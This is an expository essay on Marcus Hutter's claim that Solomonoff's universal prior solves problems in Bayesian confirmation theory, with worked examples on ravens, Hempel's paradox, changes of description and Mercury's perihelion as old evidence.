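# Hutter's universal prediction as a solution to Bayesian confirmation problems

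## Bayesian confirmation and Solomonoff's universal prior

In Bayesian confirmation theory, philosophers of science treat degrees of belief as probabilities and study how evidence should change them. Evidence confirms a hypothesis when it raises the hypothesis's probability. Calculating the change requires a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before any evidence comes in, and philosophers and statisticians have never agreed on how to choose priors. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a general method of treating every hypothesis as a computer program and giving shorter programs more weight.

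In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, argued that Solomonoff's prior solves several old problems. With it, he claimed, one can confirm universal generalizations such as "all ravens are black", predict unseen cases with growing confidence, reach nearly the same conclusions however the data are described, count old evidence in favour of a later theory, and add new theories without redoing the old probabilities. Hutter had made the same case more briefly in a 2006 conference paper, *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*; the journal version adds, among other things, bounds on single predictions. When he announced the journal version on a mailing list, Hutter advised against reading the shorter paper, which he called too dense, and presented the induction problem as solved in the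 longer one. In the paper itself, he concludes more mildly that universal prediction "solves or avoids or meliorates many foundational and philosophical problems" but needs compromises in practice.

### Bayes' rule and what it leaves open

The prior of a hypothesis H is its probability before the evidence, P(H). The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence E if H is true. The posterior, P(H | E), is the probability of H once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

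P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses under consideration.

A bent coin has either a 1/3 or a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Nothing favours one hypothesis over the other, so each has a prior of 1/2. The coin then lands heads three times in a row, which has a likelihood of 1/27 on the first hypothesis and 8/27 on the second. The posterior of the second hypothesis is (1/2 × 8/27) / (1/2 × 8/27 + 1/2 × 1/27) = 8/9, or about 0.89. This is higher than its prior of 0.50, so the three heads confirm it. Weighting each hypothesis's prediction by its posterior gives a probability of 8/9 × 2/3 + 1/9 × 1/3, or about 0.63, that the fourth toss lands heads.

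If we add a third hypothesis, that the coin has heads on both sides, and give all three a prior of 1/3, the same three heads *lower* the probability of the heads-heavy coin from 0.33 to 0.22, because the probability of the two-headed coin rises to 0.75. If the two-headed coin has a prior of only 1/1000 and the other two split the rest equally, the probability of the heads-heavy coin rises again, from 0.50 to 0.88. Whether the evidence confirms the hypothesis therefore depends on which rivals are included and on the priors, neither of which Bayes' rule provides.

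Hutter starts from this gap. Statisticians advise keeping the list of hypotheses small but large enough to contain the truth, and choosing priors that express what one already knows or, failing that, are neutral. Hutter objects that this advice is vague and lies outside the Bayesian framework. Neutrality also fails when the list is infinite, because giving every hypothesis the same positive weight makes the total exceed one. Many Bayesians accept the gap. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes an establishment view on which a prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances, fail in others, and cannot be justified absolutely. That view is wrong if Solomonoff's recipe works as Hutter believes.

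### Measuring simplicity with programs

In Solomonoff's setting, the evidence is a string of symbols, such as 1 for each head and 0 for each tail, and a complete hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to every possible string. A looser claim, such as "this coin favours heads", covers many complete hypotheses, and its probability is the sum of theirs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a longer and gentler account of the 2007 argument, maintain that one can recast any problem of induction as continuing a string of symbols.

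Solomonoff used Turing machines to rank the rules by simplicity. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealized computer with a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of instructions. By the Church–Turing thesis, such machines can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a fixed procedure. Most Turing machines do one job, but a universal machine can do the job of any other by taking a coded description of that machine as its program and imitating it, much as a laptop runs whatever software its owner installs. There are infinitely many universal machines, one for each workable way of coding the descriptions.

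The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output x. Rathmanner and Hutter compare two thousand-digit numbers. One consists entirely of 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The other is random, so its shortest program has to contain the digits themselves, and its complexity is roughly 3,300 bits, the space a thousand digits occupy. No algorithm computes K exactly. Different universal machines give different values, but for any two machines the difference stays below a constant that does not depend on x.

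For a hypothesis H, K(H) is the length of the shortest program that specifies H. The universal prior gives H the weight

w(H) = 2^−K(H)

These weights are legitimate probabilities only if they sum to at most one. They do because the machine must be able to detect where a program ends, so no valid program may be the beginning of another. If each bit is chosen by tossing a fair coin, a given program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^−ℓ. No two programs can therefore come up in the same sequence of tosses, so their probabilities sum to at most one.

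A hypothesis that takes 10 bits to specify starts with a weight of 1/1024, and one that takes 20 bits starts with about one in a million. The 20-bit hypothesis has the greater weight once the data are more than 1,024 times as probable under it as under the 10-bit hypothesis.

Hutter presents this prior as a way to reconcile Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation consistent with the observations with Occam's razor, which in Hutter's form means choosing the simplest of them. Epicurus's principle alone gives no way to choose among explanations, as Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate with a wristwatch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, but the reading fits equally well if it is three and the watch is two hours slow, or if it is ten in the morning and a friend has moved the hands as a joke. Taken strictly, Occam's razor discards the odd explanations, and no later evidence can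 restore them. The universal prior keeps them all, since 2^−K(H) is never zero, but gives less weight to those with longer descriptions. Hutter says only that this does "(some)" justice to Occam, and the qualification seems right because the prior never eliminates a hypothesis, as the strict razor would.

### Which hypotheses to include

The prior still needs a set of hypotheses. Solomonoff used every computable probability distribution, meaning every distribution for which some program can calculate the probability of any given string to any desired accuracy. This class includes the bent coins above and, as Hutter noted in 2006, all of present-day physics. Hutter adds that a physical system outside the class would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. Sterkenburg points out that this claim about nature remains an assumption about the data, and one that is hard to assess.

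Another, purely mathematical difficulty is that no program can list all the computable distributions and nothing else. The reason is easiest to see with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list exactly the computable functions that always return an answer, as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, and define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. Then g is computable and always returns an answer, but it differs from each fₙ at n, so the list is incomplete. The same obstacle applies to distributions, and without a list one cannot even approximate the weighted sum over them in an orderly way.

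Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, avoided this problem around 1970 by enlarging the class. If the list may include programs that sometimes never return an answer, the argument above no longer works, because fₙ(n) + 1 may have no value. A program can list all of these programs by running through every possible program text. A program can also list Levin's class, which consists of the lower semicomputable semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that a program can produce rising estimates of each probability that approach the true value, but its output doesn't show how far each estimate is from that value. A semimeasure is a probability assignment whose total may fall below one. After a string x, the probabilities of x0 and x1 may add up to less than that of x, and the missing part belongs to programs that print x and then nothing more.

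With this class in hand, one can write down Solomonoff's predictor as a weighted average, or mixture, of all the hypotheses in it:

ξ(x) = the sum, over every hypothesis ν in the class, of w(ν) × ν(x)

The mixture is lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the class it averages over. Hutter tells readers who are uneasy with semimeasures that they can ignore the technicality without loss. Sterkenburg is more wary of semimeasures and regards them mainly as a formal device for obtaining a class that contains a universal member.

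### Coin flips in place of a program

The second construction in Solomonoff's 1964 paper uses a universal machine that prints its output one symbol at a time and never changes a symbol it has printed. The machine's input is an endless sequence of fair coin flips instead of a program. The universal distribution M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

Any particular program of length ℓ has probability 2^−ℓ of appearing at the start of the flips. M(x) is therefore the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs whose output begins with x, excluding those that only add surplus bits to a program already counted. All flip sequences of the same length are equally likely, so the preference for simplicity arises only because more of them begin with a given short program than with a given long one. Among all 10-bit inputs, 128 begin with a given 3-bit program, because the remaining 7 bits can be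 anything, while only one begins with a given 10-bit program.

The probability that symbol a comes next after x is M(xa) / M(x). Suppose only two programs print strings beginning 010101. One is 6 bits long and keeps alternating forever, and the other is 10 bits long and prints only 1s after that point. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is then 2^−6 / (2^−6 + 2^−10) = 16/17, or about 0.94. On a universal machine, infinitely many programs contribute, but the arithmetic is the same.

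M and the mixture ξ agree up to a constant factor, so neither exceeds a fixed multiple of the other on any string. Hutter calls this a positive surprise, since M averages only over deterministic programs, while ξ also includes probabilistic hypotheses. The explanation is that uncertainty about a deterministic arrangement already behaves like chance. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, a person knows that one door hides a cat and the other a dog, and is 60 percent sure that the cat is behind the first. The arrangement isn't random, but the person's forecast is still a probability. Sterkenburg gives a sharper result, that the distributions M obtained from all universal machines are exactly the mixtures ξ obtained from all computable weightings of the hypotheses, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing a prior.

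### Dominance and the error bounds

The case for M as a predictor rests on a property called dominance. For every hypothesis ν in the class and every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ w(ν) × ν(x)

This holds because ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms like the one on the right, so it cannot be smaller than any single term. M has the same property, with a different constant. In particular, if a program of length ℓ prints an infinite sequence α, then M gives every opening stretch of α a probability of at least 2^−ℓ, because the coin flips produce that program with probability 2^−ℓ.

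A bound on M's errors follows quickly. Write aₜ for the probability that M gives to the t-th symbol of α after the symbols before it. A perfect predictor would have aₜ = 1 throughout, so 1 − aₜ is the shortfall from certainty at step t. For any number a between 0 and 1, 1 − a is at most −ln a. Add this up over the first n steps, and use the fact that the product of the aₜ is the probability M gives to the whole stretch:

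(1 − a₁) + … + (1 − aₙ) ≤ −ln(a₁ × … × aₙ) = −ln M(α₁…αₙ) ≤ ℓ ln 2

The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the inequality holds for the entire infinite sequence. The shortest program that prints α gives the best bound.

If that program is 50 bits long, the shortfalls sum to at most 50 × 0.693, or about 35, however long the sequence is. The product in the derivation also limits how many times M can give the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less. Each such step at least halves the product, which can never drop below 2^−50, so there can be at most 50 of them. The bound doesn't determine when these steps occur. For example, a short program can print a million 0s and then switch to 1s, and after so many 0s, M will give the first 1 a low probability.

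When a sequence involves real chance, the best possible prediction is the true probability of each next symbol, such as 1/2 for heads on a fair coin. Hutter therefore compares M's probabilities with those of the true source μ. He measures the gap at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum, over all possible next symbols, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. If μ is computable, the expected total of these distances over all time is at most K(μ) ln 2 for the mixture ξ, and the same bound holds for M up to an additive constant. The probabilities given by both ξ and M therefore converge to the true ones with probability 1.

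A forecast of 0.6 where the true probability is 0.5 adds about 0.01 to the total error that the bound limits. If the source can be described in 50 bits, the mixture can therefore make errors of that size on at most about 3,400 steps on average, a large number for such a simple source, but a finite one. The guarantee also carries over to decisions. Suppose each wrong decision loses at most one unit, and someone who knew the 50-bit source would lose 10,000 units in total. By Hutter's loss bound, a person who decides by the mixture would expect to lose at most about 11,700.

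These properties don't yet single out 2^−K(H), because any prior that gives every hypothesis some weight has dominance, and many priors fall as complexity rises. Hutter argues for this one on the grounds that no reasonable alternative can do much better. Suppose a short program computes another prior, w′. One can then use w′ as a code that gives likelier hypotheses shorter descriptions. Describing a hypothesis μ this way takes about −log₂ w′(μ) bits, plus the length of the program for w′. K(μ) is the length of the *shortest* description of μ, so it can't be longer than that. So w′ can exceed the universal prior on any hypothesis only by a constant factor, and can improve the error bound only by an additive constant, which is small when the program for w′ is short.

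## Confirming that all ravens are black

Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the evidence. Several standard priors assign probability zero to "all ravens are black", even though they give good predictions about single ravens.

### The zero prior

Suppose that ravens come from an infinite population in which an unknown share θ are black, and that each observation is an independent random draw. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. On this uniform prior, the probability that the first n ravens are all black is the average of θⁿ, which is 1/(n+1). Dividing the figure for n+1 ravens by the figure for n gives Laplace's rule of succession:

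P(next raven is black | n black ravens) = (n+1)/(n+2)

Under a uniform prior, after 1,000 black ravens, the next one is black with probability 99.9%. After n black ravens, the probability that the next k are *all* black is (n+1)/(n+k+1). For n = 1,000, this is about 50% for the next thousand and 0.1% for the next million. It falls to zero as k grows, so the claim that every future raven will be black has probability zero, however many black ravens have been seen. The same prior also gives probability zero to "all AIDS patients have been exposed to HIV", an example from Bayesian Spectacles' *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference*.

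Under Laplace's rule, the probability of an exception shrinks too slowly to confirm that all ravens are black. The probability of never meeting an exception is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one at each step, and it stays above zero only if the exception probabilities have a finite sum. After n ravens, all black, Laplace's exception probabilities are 1/(n+2), 1/(n+3) and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Li shows in *How to confirm "all ravens are black"?* that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's inductive methods, which generalize Laplace's rule, fail for the same reason.

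One response is to use a weaker claim, such as "at least 99% of ravens are black". Laplace's prior gives that claim a probability of 64% after 100 black ravens and more than 99.99% after 1,000. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that the strict claim that all ravens are black still needs a probability. Giving it zero means being certain that every rule has exceptions, and they consider it impractical to ban such sentences from the language.

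Another response, which Maher (2004) gives in *Probability Captures the Logic of Scientific Confirmation*, is that there are only finitely many ravens. C. D. Broad had already redone Laplace's analysis for a finite urn in 1918 (Zabell 1989). If N ravens exist and the first n are black, Laplace's prior gives the generalization a probability of (n+1)/(N+1). This starts at 1/(N+1) and rises with every black raven, so the evidence does confirm the generalization. Hutter objects that the probability is too small. After 1,000 black ravens out of a million, it is 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, so a person who reasons this way is almost certain that a non-black raven exists, whereas ornithologists believe that all ravens are black after seeing only a small fraction of them.

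### Reserving probability for a law

The repair is to set aside some prior probability for the law itself. Put half of it on θ = 1 and spread the other half evenly, as Laplace did. A run of n black ravens has probability 1 under the law and 1/(n+1) under the spread-out half, so the posterior of the law is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/(n+1)) = (n+1)/(n+2)

After 100 black ravens, the probability that all ravens are black is 101/102, or about 99%. After n black ravens, the probability that the next one is not black is 1/(n+2)². For n = 100 this is about one in 10,000, compared with one in 102 under Laplace's rule. Unlike Laplace's probabilities, these have a finite sum over all n. A single non-black raven refutes the law that all ravens are black, and the predictions then return to Laplace's.

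All of this predates 2007. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Wagenmakers, 2015) credits the idea of giving a general law its own prior probability to three papers that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane put a positive probability on one value and spread the remainder continuously over the others. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, 2023) gives his formula as (n+1)/(n+2) × (n+3)/(n+2), which equals 1 − 1/(n+2)², exactly the next-raven probability above. In the 1960s the logician Jaakko Hintikka built a system of inductive logic in which generalizations start with positive probability and the strongest one that fits the evidence approaches certainty as evidence accumulates. Even Carnap's formula needs only a small change. Li replaces the number of times each kind of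 object has appeared with its square, which makes the exception probabilities shrink fast enough. This requires giving up one of Carnap's postulates, that the probability of a kind depends only on how often it has appeared and on the total number of observations.

Confirming a universal generalization is fairly easy once the prior gives it positive probability. The remaining problem is to decide which generalizations get positive probability, and how much. The half-and-half prior still gives zero to "no ravens are black" and to "exactly half of ravens are black", and a coin or a die would need a prior with positive probability at 1/2 or 1/6. Rathmanner and Hutter add that even an irrational proportion such as 1/π might be a reasonable hypothesis. No prior can give positive probability to every number between 0 and 1. At most ten values can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred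 can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so the values with positive probability can be put in a list, unlike the real numbers between 0 and 1.

Hutter proposes giving positive weight to every computable value, that is, every number whose digits a program can print. The universal prior assigns each of them 2^−K(θ), so 0, 1 and 1/2 get large weights. Any value it leaves out has computable numbers arbitrarily close to it. Wrinch and Jeffreys had already suggested that simpler laws deserve higher priors, so this was not the first solution to the zero-prior problem. It is more general, though, because its measure of simplicity applies to any computable hypothesis.

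The universal distribution M also does not assume independent draws. Hutter thinks that assumption only roughly approximates how ornithologists find ravens and is a poor model of sunrises. If every raven observed is black, the error bound for M ensures that the probabilities it assigns at each step to the next raven not being black have a finite sum, so the all-black sequence retains a positive probability.

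### The next raven

After n black ravens, M assigns a probability of 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, to the next raven being white. A program that prints n black ravens and then a white one has to specify n, which takes at least K(n) bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length.

For most n, 2^−K(n) is at most 1/n, so M usually does about as well as Laplace's rule or better. But K(n) drops when n has a short description. An ordinary number near a million takes about 20 bits to write out, plus a few more to mark where it ends, while 2^20 (1,048,576) takes little more than a description of the number 20. M therefore gives a white raven a higher probability after 2^20 black ones than after an ordinary number of about the same size. Hutter's example is doomsday, to which M assigns a higher probability on day 2^20 than on a random day around the same time.

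Hutter admits that this looks odd but offers several defences. Programmers expected major software failures on 1 January 2000. The cells of an early embryo double in number, petals often come in Fibonacci numbers, and simple numbers appear more often on the web than complicated ones. The finite total also limits how many large spikes there can be. An observer also rarely knows the exact count, and someone who has seen "many" ravens would have to average over the possible values of n, which smooths out the spikes.

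The last point seems the best of these for ravens. Simple numbers matter in *some* processes, as with embryos and calendars, but an ornithologist starts counting at an arbitrary moment, and nothing about the birds makes the 1,048,576th observation special. But averaging helps only if the observer has lost count, because with an accurate tally the spikes are a real feature of the prediction.

M's wrong predictions are not caused by the probability it loses to programs that stop printing. Solomonoff's normalization removes this loss by dividing M's probabilities for the next symbol by their sum. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) asked whether the lower bound of 2^−K(n) on the probability of an exception still holds after normalization, and conjectured that it does. The conjecture is true because the sum is at most one, so dividing by it cannot lower the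 probability of an exception.

After n black ravens, the prediction that the next one is black fails only if the first exception is raven n+1. The generalization also fails if the first exception comes later, and the ravens seen so far rule out none of these possibilities. After a thousand black ravens, "the first white raven is number 10^100" still fits the data, and its description is short. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the probability of "all ravens are black" after n observations falls short of 1 by at least a constant times 2^−m(n), where m(n) is the lowest complexity of any number from n upwards. This complexity grows without limit, but more slowly than any computable function that does so. The probability therefore tends to 1, but more slowly than any computable rate. Any computable rule for how many black ravens suffice for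 90% belief, then 99%, 99.9% and so on will be wrong from some level onwards.

The figure of 99% after 100 ravens comes from the half-and-half prior, which weakens the contrast with Maher. The universal prior M gives no such figure until someone fixes the universal machine, and some machines give an exception a high prior probability. Rathmanner and Hutter call M's behaviour strong confirmation because the probability tends to 1, but they acknowledge that it "remains to be seen" whether M gives the right degree of confirmation.

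### Hempel's paradox

Carl Hempel's raven paradox, published in 1945, arises even for a prior that can confirm generalizations. It follows from two plausible principles. Nicod's criterion, named after the French philosopher Jean Nicod, is that observing an F that is G always confirms "all Fs are G". The equivalence condition is that evidence which confirms a hypothesis also confirms any logically equivalent one. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is a non-black non-raven, so by Nicod's criterion it confirms the second claim, and by the equivalence condition it also confirms the first, even though apples seem irrelevant to the color of ravens.

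Many Bayesians accept that seeing a non-black thing that isn't a raven confirms "all ravens are black", but argue that the effect is tiny. Suppose there are 100 ravens and a million other things that are not black, and that the only alternative is that 50 of the ravens are white. Picking a raven at random and finding it black doubles the odds in favour of the generalization. Picking a non-black thing at random and finding that it isn't a raven multiplies the odds by about 1.00005.

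Hutter's 2007 paper lists the black raven paradox among its keywords but covers only the zero-prior problem in detail. In 2009 Hutter included the paradox, which is due to Hempel, among the problems that needed more detailed investigation. In 2011 Rathmanner and Hutter modelled it with four kinds of observation: black ravens, non-black ravens, black non-ravens and non-black non-ravens. If any computable process generates the observations and never produces a non-black raven, the probability that Solomonoff's universal prior M assigns to "all ravens are black" tends to 1 with probability 1. This result holds for infinite populations and doesn't require independent sampling. Rathmanner and Hutter also wanted to derive the Bayesian answer that a black raven confirms the hypothesis far more than a white sock does. They wrote that no formal system had been shown to give this result, but that Solomonoff's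 might.

### When a black raven counts against the generalization

Leike and Hutter took a different route and showed that M violates Nicod's criterion. They begin with a universal prior built for the purpose. It mixes a small share ε of M with three simple hypotheses:

- endless green apples, with weight 1/2
- endless black ravens, with weight 1/4
- one black raven followed by endless white ones, with weight 1/4 − ε

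With ε = 0.01, belief in "all ravens are black" starts at 75% or more, because the generalization is true both in a world of apples and in a world of black ravens. The first observation, a black raven, refutes the apple hypothesis, which had provided most of the support, and leaves two hypotheses of nearly equal weight. The generalization is true under only one of them, so its probability falls to at most (0.25 + 0.01)/(0.50 − 0.01), or about 53%.

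That prior is contrived, so Leike and Hutter also prove results that hold for every universal machine. At each step they divide the programs that fit the data so far into five groups, whose weights they call A to E. A is the weight of programs that never print a non-black raven but get the new observation wrong, and B is the weight of those that eventually print one and also get the new observation wrong. C and D are the corresponding weights for programs that get it right. E is the weight of programs that print nothing more, which count in favour of the generalization because they never print a non-black raven.

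Before the observation, the odds on the generalization are (A + C + E) to (B + D). Afterwards they are C to D. A little algebra shows that the observation lowers the probability of the generalization exactly when

AD + DE > BC

For any computable sequence in which every raven is black, such as an endless run of black ravens, A and B both stay close to 2^−K(t), C stays above a fixed level, and D shrinks towards zero. AD therefore eventually becomes smaller than BC, and the outcome depends on E.

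For the unnormalized M, E is sometimes large enough to matter. Leike and Hutter construct a program that continues the sequence for as long as it can find a short description of the current step number, and searches forever at the first number that has none. The program doesn't need to contain that number, so it can be much shorter than any program that makes a wrong prediction there. When the sequence continues past that step, the stuck program no longer counts towards the generalization's probability. That probability therefore falls infinitely often, even though only black ravens appear and the long-run trend is towards 1.

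Normalization removes E. On any computable sequence without non-black ravens, every observation after some step then raises the probability of the generalization. Nicod's criterion still fails for observations that could have been made but were not. If something other than a black raven keeps turning up in a computable sequence, then at some step where it does, a black raven in its place would have lowered the probability, with or without normalization. Leike and Hutter also insert such ravens repeatedly to build an incomputable sequence on which even the normalized probability falls infinitely often.

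Leike and Hutter present these results as avoiding the paradox, since the argument about apples needs Nicod's criterion. But their result for the normalized prior covers any computable sequence without non-black ravens, including an endless run of green apples, so from some point on every green apple in that run confirms that all ravens are black. Without normalization, some of the apples must still confirm it, because its probability approaches 1 without ever reaching it. Leike and Hutter have therefore blocked the general rule that a green apple always confirms the generalization, but not every instance of the paradoxical conclusion.

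Their proof about the hypothetical black raven also works at every sufficiently late step of the run of apples. Late in such a run, another apple would raise the probability of "all ravens are black" and a black raven would lower it, the reverse of what Rathmanner and Hutter had hoped. This is less absurd than it sounds, because after a million apples and nothing else, the generalization is probable mainly because there seem to be no ravens. A raven of any colour breaks that pattern, and a single black one is little evidence about the colour of the next.

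Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is at fault, using a 1967 example from the statistician I. J. Good. One world contains 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another contains 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird drawn at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world, so if the two worlds were equally probable beforehand, drawing one lowers the probability that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%. They also imagine a friend who collects atypical objects. A black raven in that collection would hardly suggest that ravens are normally black.

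Good's example refutes the criterion as a rule for every situation, and it doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. Hempel replied that the criterion was meant for someone with no background knowledge, whereas Good's observer knows a great deal about the two worlds. The theorems are a stronger response to Hempel than the examples are, because the universal prior is supposed to describe a reasoner who starts with no data.

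The theorems establish much less about ordinary birdwatching, where ravens, apples and other objects turn up in no fixed order. Leike and Hutter consider the simplest random case, in which each observation is equally likely to be a black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. AD, DE and BC then all shrink at the same rate, and their method cannot determine which side is larger. Whether a given black raven or green apple confirms the generalization may depend on the universal machine, the particular run of observations, or both.

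## Changed descriptions, old evidence and new theories

For a fixed universal machine, the universal prior of a hypothesis depends only on that hypothesis. Hutter uses this fact to respond to the complaints that ordinary priors change when someone redescribes the problem and that they cannot handle a theory proposed after its evidence was found.

### Redescribing the ravens

Laplace's uniform prior on θ, the share of black ravens, gives the claim that θ is below 1/4 a probability of 1/4. A uniform prior on √θ gives the same claim a probability of 1/2, because θ is below 1/4 exactly when √θ is below 1/2. The ratio between the two probabilities grows as the threshold gets smaller. The claim that θ is below one in a million has probability one in a million under the first prior and one in a thousand under the second.

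Rathmanner and Hutter give a starker case, with 1,000 draws from an urn of black and white balls. If all 1,001 possible counts of black balls are equally likely, "all black" has a probability of 1/1,001. If all possible sequences are equally likely, its probability is 2^−1000. The second assumption also rules out learning, because even after 999 black balls, the probability that the last one is black is still 1/2.

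Changing the categories causes similar trouble. Suppose an ornithologist who used to record ravens as "black" or "not black" starts to divide the second group into white and coloured. Spreading probability evenly over all the ways of dividing ravens among three groups favours small shares of black. The ornithologist has learned nothing new about ravens, but the probability that more than half are black falls from 1/2 to 1/4. After ten black ravens, the next is black with probability 11/13, instead of the 11/12 that Laplace's rule gave for two groups.

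Harold Jeffreys found an exact cure for changes of scale in 1946. His prior depends on how sharply data can distinguish neighbouring values of the parameter, and this sharpness changes with the scale in just the way needed to cancel the effect. For the ravens, its density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), and "θ is below 1/4" has probability 1/3 whether one starts from θ or from √θ. It still gives probability zero to "all ravens are black", as any density does, and it does not survive regrouping. With d categories, the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior both lead to a rule of the form

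P(next is of kind a | n observations) = (nₐ + α) / (n + dα)

where nₐ counts the earlier observations of that kind. The uniform prior has α = 1 and Jeffreys' has α = 1/2. On either, the first raven is black with probability 1/2 if there are two categories and 1/3 if there are three.

Only α = 0 treats all categories alike under every grouping. This is Haldane's prior, which has an infinite total and makes a person who has seen one black raven certain that the next is black. In 1996 the statistician Peter Walley replaced the single prior with a set of priors and reported the range of probabilities they give. In one version of his model, after ten black ravens, the probability that the next is black lies between 10/11 and 1, however many colours the observer distinguishes. Before the first raven, the range is 0 to 1, which gives no guidance on how to bet.

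The universal prior puts weight on individual computable values of θ, so it has no density that a change of scale could distort. Adding a square-root routine turns any program for θ into one for √θ, and adding a squaring routine does the reverse. K(θ) and K(√θ) therefore differ by at most the length of the longer routine. If each routine takes 10 bits, the weights on the two scales differ by a factor of at most 1,024 for every θ.

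Regrouping takes a little more work because each share of black ravens is compatible with many divisions of the rest into white and coloured. The weight of that share is the sum of the weights of these divisions. The sum cannot be much smaller than 2^−K(θ), since the division with no coloured ravens takes only a few more bits to describe than θ. It also cannot be much larger, because the sums form another prior that a short program can approximate from below, and no such prior exceeds the universal one by more than a constant factor.

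A factor of 1,024 is a weaker guarantee than the factor of 2 in the first example, but it covers every hypothesis at once, whereas the two uniform priors disagree without limit as the claims become more extreme. The constant still matters when data are scarce. If one hypothesis gains a factor of 1,024 from the change of scale and its rival loses as much, the odds between them shift by a factor of about a million. The guarantee also covers only simple transformations, since a redescription that needs a long table adds the table's length to the constant. Jeffreys' prior is therefore better for a plain change of scale. Hutter's is better for regrouping, or for a parameter over which probability cannot be spread evenly, such as an arbitrary whole number.

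### Mercury's perihelion

The perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, moves slowly round the sun. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1915 Einstein derived an excess of 43 arcseconds per century from general relativity (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had measured 45 ± 5. Physicists took the result as strong support for the theory, even though Einstein had known of the anomaly since at least 1907, according to *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022).

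The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980) that Bayesians cannot agree with the physicists. He reasoned that by 1915 the evidence E was certain, so P(E) = 1. Anything certain is also certain given the theory T, so P(E | T) = 1, and Bayes' rule gives P(T | E) = P(T). A little doubt about the evidence hardly helps. If T entails E and P(E) is 0.99, then E raises the probability of T from 0.200 to only 0.202.

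This argument involves several questions, two of which Daniel Garber distinguished in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983). One is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for general relativity today, when it no longer changes anyone's mind. The other is what Einstein learned in 1915, when the orbit raised his confidence in the theory. Hutter adds the question of what prior a theory should have if someone invents it after the evidence is in.

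### A prior for a theory nobody has thought of

If physicists in 1900 divided all their probability among Newton's theory and its existing rivals, general relativity would have none when Einstein proposed it. They could reserve some for "none of the above", but then they would have to say how probable Mercury's motion is under theories that nobody has stated. Glymour shows that leaving this likelihood out of the calculation makes the probabilities inconsistent.

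Hutter answers that the universal class already contains every computable hypothesis, whether or not anyone has proposed it. General relativity had the same prior, 2^−K(GR), in 1859 as in 1915. Rathmanner and Hutter add that a scientist who works with a short list of theories can give a new theory its universal prior and then update on all the evidence, as if the theory had been on the list from the start. The older theories keep their priors, but their posteriors fall if the new theory predicts the evidence well.

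Suppose Newton's theory takes 100 bits to describe and Einstein's takes 110, and that the anomaly has a probability of one in a million under Newton's theory and is certain under Einstein's. The prior odds are 1,024 to 1 against Einstein's theory. The evidence multiplies its odds by a million, which leaves them at about 977 to 1 in favour. The calculation does not depend on whether people found the theory or the evidence first.

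Glymour had already criticized Jeffreys's simplicity priors. Glymour argued that few simple relations between measured quantities have survived further study, and that a rational scientist would not ignore that experience. The universal prior avoids part of this objection because it is meant to precede all scientific experience, which then counts as data. Glymour's other objection still applies, that scientists' actual degrees of belief probably do not follow an ordering by simplicity.

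### Confirmation without a date

The universal prior also allows known evidence to confirm a theory. Before any data, it gives Mercury's motion a probability below 1, regardless of what physicists knew in 1915, so one can ask how far the evidence raises the theory's probability.

Other Bayesians had tried to get the same result by asking how much E would raise the probability of T for someone who did not know E. Glymour doubted that this question has a definite answer. Belief in the anomaly grew over decades. Simon Newcomb recalculated it around 1890 and got a substantially higher figure than Le Verrier, and both had cut off an infinite series without proving that it converged. Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's value by a different method only in 1912, so no single day's degree of belief is the right one to use. *Reply to Sprenger's "A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence"* (Pregel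 2023) explains why one also cannot neatly delete E from a set of beliefs. A person who is certain of E is also certain of "E or Q" for any Q, and it is unclear what probability these statements should have once E is removed. The universal prior requires no deletion, because one starts with an empty record and adds only the data one wants to keep.

Colin Howson reached a similar position without Kolmogorov complexity. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, treats probability as a relation between statements, which does not depend on what anyone knows at a given time. General relativity entails the anomaly and classical theory makes it extremely unlikely, so the evidence favours general relativity by a very large factor, but that factor is not enough on its own. Howson imagines a hypothesis that states the exact share of heads observed in 100 tosses of a fair-looking coin and adds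 that most of the moon is made of green cheese. Nobody would believe this hypothesis, even though it makes the observed share certain and the fair-coin hypothesis does not. Howson concludes that confirmation needs priors, but says only that general relativity's prior was not negligible, whereas Hutter's rule would give it a number.

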